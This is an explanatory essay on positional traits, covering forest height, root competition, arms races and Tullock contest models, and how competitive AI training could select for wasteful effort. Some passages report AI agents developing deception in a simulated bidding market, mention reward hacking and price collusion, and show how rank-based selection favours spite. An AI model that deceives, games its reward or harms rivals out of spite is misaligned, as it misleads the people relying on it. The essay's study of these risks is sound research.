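# Wasteful positional traits in AI agents trained against each other

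## What a positional trait is and how AI agents are trained against each other

A positional trait is one that takes resources to develop or maintain and whose benefit depends on having more of it than rivals. Height in forest trees is an example. A trunk takes wood and energy to build, and it benefits a tree by lifting its leaves above its neighbours'. Once all the trees are tall, none has this advantage. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins compares the canopy of a mature forest to a meadow on stilts. The canopy gathers sunlight at about the same rate as a grassland would, so the trunks use a lot of wood and energy without adding any light.

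Something similar can happen to AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers often improve these agents by making them compete and keeping whatever wins. This selects for skills that would be valuable anywhere, but it may also select for traits such as extra computing time or aggression, which, like a tall trunk, help only against opponents that have less of them.

### Three tests

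Dawkins imagines a forest in which every tree somehow stops growing at 10 feet. One mutant grows to 11. The extra light is worth more to it than the resources it uses to grow the extra foot of trunk, so its descendants spread. Once every tree is 11 feet tall, they all use resources on that extra foot without getting any more light than before, and a 12-foot mutant now has the advantage. Trees stop getting taller when another foot would take more resources than the extra light is worth to the individual tree, regardless of how much the forest as a whole loses.

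From this case come three tests for a positional trait:

1. The trait pays only by exceeding what rivals have.
2. It uses up something of value that could have gone elsewhere, such as wood, money or computation.
3. Its benefit vanishes when every rival has as much of it, or when the rivals are gone.

A tree alone in an open field illustrates the last of these. Its crown could spread over the ground without losing any light. Lindh, Falster and colleagues (2018) model forest growth in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* and also argue that a costly trunk makes little sense without competition for light.

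A formula combines the tests. Let an agent have an amount *x* of the trait while each rival has *r*. The trait is then worth *b*(*x* − *r*) − *c*(*x*) to the agent, where *b* is the benefit of being ahead, *c* is what the agent gives up to have the trait, and *b*(0) = 0. An agent that is ahead may gain overall. If every agent has the same amount, or if the rivals are removed, there is no benefit and the trait is worth −*c*(*x*).

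For an AI agent, removing the rivals is usually the easier test to run, but it can mislead. Negotiating skill, for example, is worthless to an agent on its own, but two agents that both negotiate well may both gain from it. A trait that is useless in isolation is positional only if it also passes the first test.

The term "positional good" comes from economics. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, credits it to Fred Hirsch, who used it in 1976, and explains it with two choices. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Frank infers that people spend too much on housing and too little on leisure, much as rival nations overspend on weapons.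 He adds that there would be no arms race if relative standing mattered equally in both domains. The waste comes from moving resources from a use with value of its own to one where only the comparison counts, which is why the second test matters.

Frank's houses are positional because of how people value them, but an AI agent's trait can be positional because of how the environment gives out rewards, even if nobody cares about rank. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best on some measure. Even if all models converge on the same performance in the long run, the model with the most computing power may keep winning the contract by a tiny margin.

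### What else competition can produce

An agent overfits to an opponent when it learns that opponent's habits and little else. Humans can do the same. In an experiment by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), two human games testers played a capture-the-flag video game against a fixed pair of AI agents on one map. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had mapped the agents' preferred routes and avoided them. When the map changed with every game, they won only 25% of the time. Their advantage was specific to those agents on that map, whereas a tree's extra height helps it against any shorter neighbour. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, notes that training against a diverse set of opponents can make a strategy more robust. That should help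 against overfitting, but it offers no obvious protection against a positional trait, since more of the trait helps against every opponent in the set.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. An agent can do it without rivals. A positional trait can emerge even when the score accurately measures winning, which is what the designers asked for.

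Collusion benefits the competitors, whereas a positional trait leaves them worse off. If several sellers' pricing programs keep prices high together, the sellers earn more and their customers bear the loss. A generally useful skill fails the third test because it remains useful without opponents. For example, an agent that learned to navigate a maze while chasing opponents can still navigate it after they are gone.

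Being wasteful is also different from being harmful. A tall trunk is wasteful, but few people would call it harmful. Successful collusion harms customers and may leave the colluders no worse off. Deception can be both harmful and wasteful. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a simulated market, the Bidding Arena, in which AI agents bid repeatedly and revise their strategies by reflecting on the results. Deception consistently emerged as they did this. A false bid harms whoever relies on it. It is also wasteful if lying takes effort and, once every bidder lies, the same bidders win the contracts as would have won if everyone had been honest.

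### How agents train against each other

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the agent's expected total reward.

**Multi-agent reinforcement learning** puts several such agents into one environment. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle. At each time step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The environment then changes in response to their combined actions and gives each agent its own reward. The learning algorithm updates each policy to increase that agent's accumulated reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

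*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each agent's return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents are still learning. Designers can give all the agents the same reward, making them a team, or make one agent's gain another's loss. Positional traits need an arrangement that rewards an agent for being ahead of others.

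In **self-play**, an agent trains against earlier copies of itself. Training begins with a single policy, often a random one. The program saves a copy of the policy and has the agent play many games against that copy. The copy stays fixed while the program adjusts the agent to win more games. The program then saves the improved version and repeats the process.

Versions of self-play differ mainly in which copy of itself the learner plays. In the simplest, the opponent is always the latest copy. According to Zhang and colleagues, this works well when strategies are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this doesn't hold, the learner can cycle through the same strategies. Other versions draw opponents evenly from all earlier copies, or only from the more recent ones. Opponents can also be chosen by win rate. If the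 learner beats a given copy with probability *x*, the program may weight that copy by (1 − *x*) raised to some power, which favours the hardest opponents and drops any that the learner always beats. The weight *x*(1 − *x*) favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time.

Self-play is a useful way to train agents because it keeps supplying an opponent of about the right strength, one that exploits the learner's errors and so gives it a reason to correct them. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, give the example of someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes it a game that people have studied for millennia.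 Leibo and colleagues call the series of challenges that arises this way an autocurriculum, and they acknowledge that it may repeat itself without producing anything new.

**Population-based training** adds copying between agents. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, presented it as a general way to tune machine-learning models, and it runs as follows:

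1. Many models train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how large each adjustment is).
2. The program measures each model's performance at intervals.
3. Where a model lags, the program overwrites it with a copy of a better one.
4. The program alters the copied hyperparameters a little, and training resumes.

The models do not have to interact. One measure in the 2017 experiments was BLEU, a standard score for machine translation quality. The copying step compared the models with one another, but a translation model could improve its rank only by translating better and could not lower another model's score.

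The capture-the-flag experiment used the same method in a setting where the agents did meet. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents in parallel in two-against-two matches on randomly generated maps. They preferred a population to plain self-play because self-play can be unstable and, in its basic form, does not let many agents train at once. A matchmaking scheme picked teammates and opponents of similar skill using Elo, a chess rating system that estimates strength from results. Within matches, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, the program estimated how likely one agent's team was to beat another's. If the chance was low enough, it replaced the weaker agent's policy, internal rewards and hyperparameters with those of the stronger one, with occasional random changes. Winning therefore determined both which agents the program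 copied and which internal rewards the surviving agents learned from.

### Relative and absolute scores

Win rates, ranks and Elo ratings are relative scores, which measure how an agent does compared with others. An absolute score doesn't depend on who else is competing. Suppose four driving agents race each other in pairs and all learn at the same speed, so they are equally good at every stage.

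| Stage | Lap time on an empty track | Fuel spent per race on blocking rivals | Win rate of every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 seconds | None | 50% |
| All have learned to take corners well | 80 seconds | None | 50% |
| All have also learned to block | 80 seconds | 2 litres | 50% |

Lap time is the absolute score here. By the second row, every agent is 20 seconds faster, which would be useful on any road. By the third, every agent burns two litres of fuel per race without winning more often. The win rate is the same in every row, so it isn't enough to distinguish the useful lesson from the useless one. If the learning algorithm rewards only wins, it can reinforce both. An agent that learned to block slightly before the others would win more races for a while, and the algorithm would reinforce blocking just as it reinforced good cornering.

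Real experiments have the same difficulty. In the capture-the-flag work, Jaderberg and colleagues point out that measured skill depends on the teammates and opponents in the evaluation, which is not a problem in single-agent tasks. They used scripted bots and 40 human players as reference points, none of whom had taken part in training.

### Why competitive training is a concern

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents go wrong in their Cooperative AI Foundation report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. These pressures include training and the choices by developers, users and regulators that determine which models survive and spread. They consider it plausible that evolution favoured conflict-prone dispositions in humans, including aggression, deception and spitefulness towards outsiders, and warn that competitive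 training could favour them in AI systems too. They single out two situations: selection on performance relative to other agents, and goals that directly oppose each other, as when several agents try to control one limited resource.

Spite means accepting a loss to impose a larger one on rivals, and it shows why relative scoring in particular might matter. An agent that gives up one point to make its only opponent lose two lowers its absolute score but improves its relative one.

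So far this is mostly reasoning by analogy. Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and they list this among questions that remain "largely unanswered". The few exceptions they cite include an experiment in which repeated play and self-critique made language models bargain more aggressively.

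Some newer evidence points the same way, though not all of it concerns selection. Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can act even on agents that do not adapt. *Evolving Deception* bears fairly directly on selection because its agents revise their strategies as they compete. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) tested competitive pressure by placing language models in debates with extreme competitive stakes, and found that both their performance and their reliability suffered. The pressure came from the instructions and the set-up, with no further training, so the result is weak evidence about what competition would instil in a model over time.

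There is even less direct research on waste. Researchers have a reason to look for aggression and deception because they are visibly harmful. A habit that merely uses up computing time, with no advantage left once every rival has it, is easier to overlook and doesn't show up in win rates. Much of the case therefore has to draw on biology, the economics of contests, and experiments on game-playing agents and language models that researchers mostly designed to answer other questions.

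## How natural selection wastes resources on competition

A heritable trait spreads by natural selection if its carriers leave more offspring than others in the same population, even if the trait lowers what the population produces as a whole. Ecologists call the result a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. All the herders therefore add animals, and all end up worse off.

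Plants are convenient to study because researchers can weigh what each one puts into stems and roots and what it has left for seeds.

### Tree height as a game

*On strategies of plant behaviour* (Morris, Lundberg and Brown, 2016) treats the race for light as a game in which each tree does best by growing slightly taller than its neighbours. The race ends because the drawbacks of height increase as trees get taller. A taller trunk contains more tissue that captures no light, and it has to carry water further.

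As an example with invented figures, suppose each tree in a closed canopy takes in 50 units of energy a year. A tree one metre taller than its neighbours gets just over 4 units more, which it takes from them by shading them. The first metre of trunk uses 0.2 units a year, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and so on. In a forest 4 metres tall, a mutant that grows a fifth metre uses 1 more unit and gains just over 4. Its descendants spread until every tree is 5 metres tall. No tree then gets the extra energy, but each still uses 1 unit a year on its fifth metre. The same thing happens at each height until the trees reach 20 metres, when another metre would use 4.2 units, more than it would gain. By then, the trunk uses 42 of each tree's 50 units.

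The outcome depends heavily on how much a tree gains by being taller than its neighbours:

| Yearly gain from being a metre taller | Height at which growth stops | Yearly cost of the trunk | Energy left for seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 2 units | 10 metres | 11 units | 39 units |
| Just over 4 units | 20 metres | 42 units | 8 units |
| Just over 5 units | 22 metres, where the trees can no longer reproduce | 50.6 units | None |

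*Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a 2014 model by the ecologist Farrior in which competition for light can end in two ways. When trees share light completely, ever taller mutants take over until the stand cannot reproduce. When each tree has partly exclusive use of its own space, a taller tree shades itself as well as others and gets only half the benefit. Growth then stops at a height where the forest can survive, but the forest still uses its resources much less efficiently than it could.

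The height at which growth stops is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once every tree uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. That height need not be good for the forest. With the figures above, trees 5 metres tall would have 47 units left for seeds, but such a forest would not last, because a 6-metre mutant could invade it.

*Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) applies this reasoning to the world's vegetation, describing its vertical structure as inefficient for growth and as the outcome of arms races. Real plants also have reasons to stop growing upward early. Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand* describes an experiment in which Nagashima and Hikosaka raised or lowered potted plants of a common weed, *Chenopodium album*, in a dense outdoor stand. The raised plants slowed their upward growth and stayed about level with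 their neighbours, although extra height could have brought them more light. Stem thickness also changed, which suggests that plants trade height against the risk of falling over.

### Why plants that share soil grow too many roots

A new root takes up some nutrients that no plant would otherwise have reached and some that a neighbour's roots would have absorbed. Only the first kind adds to the total harvest, but both benefit the plant equally.

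Morris and colleagues turn this into an equation. Suppose *N* plants share a patch of soil, their combined roots *r* take up *H*(*r*) nutrients, and each plant's share of the nutrients equals its share of the roots. At the evolutionarily stable strategy,

(1/*N*) × *H*′(*r*) + ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × *H*(*r*)/*r* = *c*,

where *c* is the cost of one unit of root. *H*′(*r*) is what one more unit would add to the total harvest, and *H*(*r*)/*r* is the average harvest per unit. For a plant alone, *N* is 1 and the second term vanishes, so it stops growing roots when the next one would add less than it costs. In a crowd, the average matters more. Because each extra root adds less than the one before, the average stays above the marginal gain, and the plants keep growing roots that cost more than they add to the total.

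In the extreme case, the plants already take up all the nutrients, so competing harder only moves nutrients from one plant to another. Suppose the soil supplies 100 units and each plant needs 1 to maintain itself. If no plant used any nutrients to compete, the soil could support 100 plants. In Morris and colleagues' model, it supports 10, which together use the other 90 units to compete.

Competition for light is harsher because a taller plant gets a disproportionate share. If each plant's share depends on the square of its investment, the same patch supports about two plants, which spend 98 units on competing. So Morris and colleagues expect competition for light to produce a few large trees that put most of their resources into the stem and leaves.

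### The soybean experiment and its critics

*Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (Gersani, Brown and colleagues, 2001) tested this idea on soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants had their own soil. Others shared soil in pairs, with twice the space and nutrients, so the resources per plant were the same.

The plants that shared soil produced 85% more root mass than those with their own soil. The plants with their own soil produced 30% more seed by weight, because they had more pods (8.70 per plant against 7.66), more seeds per pod (1.87 against 1.72) and slightly heavier seeds. Total plant mass did not differ, so the sharers had put material into roots that they could have put into seeds.

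Critics questioned whether competition caused the extra roots. Although the soil per plant was equal, a plant that shared soil could send its roots through twice as much of it as a plant on its own, and the additional room may itself have encouraged root growth. Neighbours also complicated the comparison by depleting nutrients in the soil that a plant's roots reached. Critics questioned the measurements too, because roots from two plants tangle together and researchers weigh them in bulk, which can distort the ratio of shoot to root if one plant is bigger than the other.

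Cabal (2022) defends the original design in *Root tragedy of the commons*, an opinion article that reviews the dispute. Cabal argues that the plant with its own soil is meant to show how much root a given amount of soil should hold. Two plants sharing two pots' worth of soil would do best with the same total amount of root as two separate plants, so anything above that is excess. Adding nutrients to replace what the neighbour takes would remove the cause of the excess.

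Cabal also recalculated the original model for ten plants in a fixed amount of soil. The net gain per plant was 0.3396 when each had its own compartment, 0.2333 when pairs shared and 0.2032 when all ten shared. A single neighbour therefore reduced a plant's net gain by 31%, while nine neighbours reduced it by only 40%. Cabal acknowledges that the defence assumes a plant without competitors grows the most profitable amount of root.

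Later experiments gave mixed results. Murphy and Dudley (2007), in *Above‐ and below‐ground competition cues elicit independent responses*, also found that soybeans put more into roots when they had root neighbours, but the plants grew more overall and did not put less into reproduction. In an experiment described in Botany One's *Two plants in a pot, intraspecific root competition in soybean and sunflower*, Chen and colleagues gave each plant its own half of a pot, divided by either solid plastic or a mesh that let water and nutrients through. Soybeans grew the same amount of root with either divider, while sunflowers tended to grow less root when they had a neighbour behind the mesh.

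Cabal argues that the mesh experiment tests whether soybeans respond to a neighbour's chemical signals, rather than to competition for nutrients. Chemical signals cross the mesh, but if identical plants deplete both halves equally, there is no difference in concentration to drive nutrients across, so neither plant can take much from the other. On this reading, soybeans don't respond to detecting a neighbour, but they may still grow too many roots when a neighbour drains the soil they share. That would reconcile Chen and colleagues' result with the 2001 experiment, but not Murphy and Dudley's. The evidence that soybeans grow more roots when they share soil is thus stronger than the evidence that this makes them produce fewer seeds.

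Even a perfect comparison of this kind could miss some waste. If past competition has made excess root growth a fixed trait of a species, a plant will grow the extra roots whether or not it has a neighbour. Cabal suggests looking for such a trait by comparing wild plants with cultivated varieties.

### Old and modern wheat

*Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* (Zhu, Weiner and colleagues, 2022) compared eight spring wheat varieties released over about a century. At the standard planting density, the newer varieties had less root growth and more growth above ground than the older ones. At half that density, they had less growth above ground.

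The researchers then grew a traditional variety and one released in 1997, both separately and mixed together. The modern wheat produced more and heavier grains when grown separately, but the traditional wheat did better in the mixture. Each variety made up half the mixed plants, and the traditional wheat yielded 73% of what it produced alone, compared with 30% for the modern wheat. The traditional variety's competitiveness helped it against a weaker competitor but not when every plant had it, as one would expect of a positional trait.

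A greenhouse experiment linked this to roots. With one plant in each half of a pot, traditional wheat behind a solid divider had about 26% less root and 33% more shoot than traditional wheat behind a mesh. The modern variety responded the same way, but less strongly. This is better evidence than the soybean results that competition takes resources from other growth, though the experiment tested only two varieties and the effect was weaker in more crowded pots. If Cabal is right about what crosses a mesh, the wheat was responding at least partly to signs of a neighbour, not only to missing nutrients. Zhu and colleagues attribute the change in modern wheat to breeders choosing plants by the yield of a whole crop.

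The response is not universal even among crops. Zhu and colleagues list soybean, Kenya beans and peas among the species that researchers have reported to grow more root and produce less seed under competition. They list oats among the species whose roots respond only to the available nutrients.

### The Red Queen hypothesis

Unlike a forest at its final height, many competitors never stop changing. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. People now often use the name for any contest in which rivals keep adapting without gaining on each other, though Van Valen's own argument was about extinction.

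According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, Van Valen began with the fossil lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms and plotted how many of the groups that arose together were still alive at each age. On a logarithmic scale, the points tended to fall on a straight line, which means that a group's risk of extinction does not depend on its age. Van Valen's *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979) gives the fraction surviving to age *x* as *e*^(−*ax*), where *a* is the extinction rate, and the expected remaining lifespan as 1/*a* at every age. If half the genera in a group die out within 10 million years, half of the remainder will die out in the next 10 million.

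Van Valen claimed this only within groups that share a way of life. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a close reading of his paper, notes that extinction rates differed between groups and that early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones.

The result was puzzling because natural selection ought to make surviving species better at surviving. Van Valen argued that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. When one species does better, others with the same way of life do worse, and over time the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Conditions for each species therefore deteriorate at a roughly constant average rate.

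Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) call the fossil claim controversial in *Running with the Red Queen* and note that other researchers have questioned the strength of the evidence. More recently, University of Zurich researchers modelled data from 20,000 shark and ray fossils and found that younger species were more likely to die out (Nautilus, *What does evolutionary age have to do with a species extinction*, 2025). Van Valen also recognised that a nearly straight line can hide a good deal of variation. In his simulations, combining two equally large groups produced a curve that was hard to tell from a straight line when their extinction rates differed by less than a factor of about three.

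The broader idea of continual adaptation does not depend on constant extinction rates or imply waste. According to Occam's Typewriter, Van Valen's hypothesis allows species to improve over time. Such improvements may be useful for more than keeping up with rivals. Waste can also continue without further adaptation. Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, illustrates continual adaptation with trees that grow ever taller, but a forest keeps spending resources on trunks long after the trees have stopped getting taller.

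### Arms races within and between species

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, explain how adaptation on one side can drive adaptation on the other. When predators change, for example, this alters which prey survive. The prey evolve a defence, which alters which predators eat well. If this continues, both sides may escalate.

Dawkins and Krebs distinguish symmetric arms races, in which both sides compete in the same way, from asymmetric ones, in which their roles differ. Males competing for mates are in a symmetric race, while cuckoos are in an asymmetric race with the birds that raise their chicks. A race within a species can also be asymmetric, as when queen and worker ants conflict over how much to invest in different offspring.

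Traits in symmetric races within a species fit the definition of a positional trait most closely, because all the competitors can have the same trait and none gains when all increase it equally. Dawkins and Krebs argue that competing species are less likely to get into such a race because they tend to diverge, for instance by using different resources. Members of one species have less scope to diverge because their needs are so similar.

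An attacker and a defender evolve different traits, such as a snake's resistance to poison and a newt's poison. These traits can still cancel out, so that the snake gets as many meals as before while both animals use more resources, but there is less reason to expect this than when rivals evolve the same trait. Under Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle, selection is stronger on a rabbit than on a fox because the rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. Rabbits may therefore get ahead of foxes.

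### How an arms race ends

A race can settle at a stable size when going further would do more harm than good, as with trees. Dawkins and Krebs add that one side may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own, or both may reach an optimum together, as flowers and bees may have done.

An arms race can also cycle. Suppose prey become so heavily defended that the defence does them more harm than good. Less defended prey then do better, and predators no longer need weapons that use so many resources. Once the predators have lost those weapons, a modest defence is worth having again. Brockhurst and colleagues cite wild parsnip and the webworms that eat it as a case where chemical defences fit this pattern, though they say the downward phase is less well documented than the upward one.

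Another kind of cycle involves no escalation. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, so rare types do better until they become common themselves. In laboratory experiments that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, bacteria at first became more resistant to a virus, and the virus became more infectious. The drawbacks of resistance built up until further increases gave no net benefit, and the populations then shifted to this kind of cycle, with different types of bacteria and virus replacing one another. In soil, where nutrients were scarce and resistance had greater drawbacks, the initial escalation did not occur.

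Selection among individuals can drive a population extinct because it does not depend on whether the population will survive. Morris and colleagues refer to models of "evolutionary suicide", in which traits that benefit each individual eventually kill off the population, and Farrior's forest without seeds shows how that could happen. Dawkins and Krebs suggested that a runaway race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage", in a passage quoted by Evilutionary Biologist's *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008). These are models and a conjecture, and none documents an extinction caused this way.

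### Conditions that make waste likely

Competition is most likely to be wasteful when competitors share a resource that their efforts cannot increase. Growing more roots is partly productive if they take up nutrients that would otherwise go unused. But when the plants already absorb all the nutrients, extra roots only shift nutrients from one plant to another.

For competition to become wasteful, individuals must also benefit from exceeding their neighbours, and the more they benefit, the further the competition escalates. By contrast, in Morris and colleagues' model of defence against plant-eating animals, defence protects a plant without taking anything from its neighbours. In their worked example, the evolutionarily stable amount of defence also supported the largest population, so selection on individuals is not wasteful in itself.

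Selection among individuals becomes wasteful when combined with the other two conditions, because a population that holds back can be invaded by individuals that don't. The capture-the-flag training described earlier met all three conditions. Each match had only one win, a team won by outdoing its opponents, and the program chose which individual agents to copy.

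## Why selection by relative score raises spending above the rational level

In the forest model, trees stop growing when another metre would take more energy than it brings the individual tree. But when a small group copies whichever member ranks highest, spending can rise past the point where it benefits even the individual that spends. Economists have calculated the size of this excess in a simple model of a contest, where nobody recovers the effort they spend and more effort raises the chance of winning a prize.

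### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the model in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources on winning a privilege, such as a monopoly, instead of producing something. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, sets it out as follows. There are *n* players and a prize worth *V*. Player *i* spends *xᵢ*, and its chance of winning is

*xᵢʳ* / (*x₁ʳ* + *x₂ʳ* + … + *xₙʳ*).

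A player's expected payoff is this chance multiplied by *V*, minus what the player spent. Losers get nothing back.

The exponent *r* sets how strongly the result depends on spending. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of spending buys one ticket. When *r* is 2, a player that spends twice as much as its only rival is four times as likely to win. As *r* grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins.

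The effort in this model produces nothing, so all of it is waste from the group's point of view. Economists use "dissipation" to mean the share of the prize's value that the players together spend competing for it.

### What a player spends to maximise its own payoff

A player that cares only about its own payoff keeps spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. If its chance of winning is *p* and it is spending *x*, another unit raises that chance by *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)/*x*. When all *n* players spend the same amount, *p* is 1/*n*. The extra winnings are therefore *r* × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *V*/*x*, and setting them equal to 1 gives

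*x* = (*n* − 1)*rV*/*n*².

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own spending alone. The formula holds as long as *r* is no more than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two players and 1.25 for five. Total spending is then (*n* − 1)*rV*/*n*, which never exceeds *V* because any player that expected a loss could spend nothing and end up with zero.

With two players, a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, each player spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, so on average it wins 50 and nets 25.

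### What happens when players copy the leader

Now suppose one player spends 50 while its rival stays at 25. The bigger spender has a two-thirds chance of winning and nets 66.7 − 50 = 16.7. The rival nets 33.3 − 25 = 8.3. Both net less than before, but the rival loses more, so the bigger spender ranks first. If players copy whoever did best, both will come to spend 50, and neither will net anything.

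The first increase can be much smaller. A player that raises its spending from 25 to 26 loses about 0.02 and makes its rival lose about 0.98. A procedure that copies the higher-scoring player is enough to produce this kind of spite, even without ill will.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, defined stability for strategies under this kind of selection. The usual definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinite population, where one mutant has no noticeable effect on the average payoff of everyone else. In a small population, a mutant can rank above the others by lowering their payoffs. Under Schaffer's definition, a strategy is therefore stable if no mutant gets a higher payoff than the other players get while the mutant is present.

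Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied this definition to Tullock's model. The stable level of spending is

*x* = *rV*/*n*,

which is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the Nash level. The factor comes from the way one player's gain affects the others. When a player raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the other *n* − 1 players together lose one point, so each loses 1/(*n* − 1) of a point on average. The player's lead over a typical rival therefore grows by 1 + 1/(*n* − 1) points, or *n*/(*n* − 1). The extra effort costs the same as before, but it buys more lead than it buys winnings, so selection by rank supports more of it.

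In the raffle case, copying the leader pushes total spending to 100, the full value of the prize. If the total is below 100, each unit spent returns more than one unit on average, so whoever spends most also nets most. If the total is above 100, each unit spent loses money on average, so the lowest spender ranks first.

| Players | *r* | Total spending if each maximises its own payoff | Total spending under selection by rank | Net payoff per player in each case |
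|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 25 and 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 100 | 4 and 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 100 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75 | 150 | 12.5 and −25 |

In the last row, each player spends 75 for an even chance of winning 100, so each expects to lose 25. Either could drop out and lose nothing, but the other would then be certain to win and would net 25. The player that dropped out would rank last, so nobody would copy it.

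### The size of the pool

Each contest may involve only a few players from a larger pool. Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, gives the stable spending when a pool of *N* players sends *n* at random to each contest:

*x* = (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *N*/(*N* − 1) × *rV*.

In two-player contests over a prize of 100 with *r* = 1, selection by relative score leads each player to spend 50 in a pool of two, 27.8 in a pool of 10 and 25.3 in a pool of 100. In a large pool, a spiteful player still hurts its opponent, but most of the players it has to outrank are in other contests and lose nothing, so the effect of relative selection almost disappears.

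A large pool does not keep spending down if agents are compared only with their direct opponents. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, distinguishes the players in the mutant's own contest from those who only observe it. A large pool brings spending close to the Nash level if the comparison includes everyone equally, but spending rises to the fully spiteful level if it includes only the mutant's direct opponents, however many other players there are. By this reasoning, a pool of a thousand agents would behave like a pool of two if a program paired them off and replaced the lower scorer in each pair with a copy of the higher.

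### Applying the model to training

Economists developed this theory for lobbyists, firms and animals, so applying it to AI training is an inference. Agents resemble the Nash case if each learns to increase its own reward and that reward includes a penalty for effort. Population-based training, which replaces weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, resembles the evolutionary case if the population is small or if the program compares agents with their direct opponents.

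There is some evidence for the first half of this mapping, but the second half rests on theory alone. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, Elkind and Ghosh (2024) study players that keep adjusting towards their own best response. They conclude that such players should reach the unique Nash equilibrium even when their costs differ, provided that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. Best response is an idealised form of learning, but *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) describes tests with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In a two-round elimination contest between two strong and two weak competitors, the agents ended with little to gain by changing their strategies, as expected near a Nash equilibrium.

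The relative score causes the overspending, regardless of the training algorithm. Leininger proves that players who each maximise their lead over the average rival spend exactly as much as they would under selection by rank. A developer who rewards agents for their margin over opponents should therefore expect each agent to spend *rV*/*n* under ordinary reinforcement learning, even without copying.

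Selection can also act on what agents want. In Leininger's 2008 model, players choose their spending rationally, but evolution shapes their preferences. In one example with a prize of 100, one player maximises its own payoff and the other maximises its lead. The first spends 22.2 and nets 11.1, while the second spends 44.4 and nets 22.2. The second player earns less than the 25 it would get if both were self-interested, but it earns twice as much as its rival, so its preferences spread in a small population. When contests are between two players drawn from a population of *N*, players with the stable preferences maximise their own payoff minus 1/(*N* − 1) of their rival's. They subtract all of the rival's payoff in a population of two and about 3% of it in a population of 30.

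The capture-the-flag training described earlier had a similar structure, because the program copied the internal rewards that winning agents learned from. Leininger's result suggests that the same process could favour internal rewards for harming rivals if effort counted against the score. With 30 agents, this pressure would be weak unless the program compared agents with their own opponents.

### Costs that never enter the score

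In the contests so far, each player's effort is subtracted from its payoff. Many training scores leave out some of the resources an agent uses. A win rate, for example, is the same whether an agent used one second of computing time per move or ten. This omission is a separate cause of waste, and it applies even if no agent is spiteful and the pool is enormous.

Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 with *r* = 1, but the score subtracts only a tenth of what their effort costs. If each agent maximises its own score, it spends 250 and scores 50 − 25 = 25, as in the original example, but its true result is 50 − 250 = −200. If the score leaves out the cost entirely, each agent's spending rises until it runs out of computing time or more effort stops helping it win.

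The effects of the two causes multiply. If the score included only a tenth of the cost, selection by rank would double spending again, from 250 to 500 each. Charging the full cost would reduce spending to 25 each among self-interested agents, but only to 50 each among agents selected by rank.

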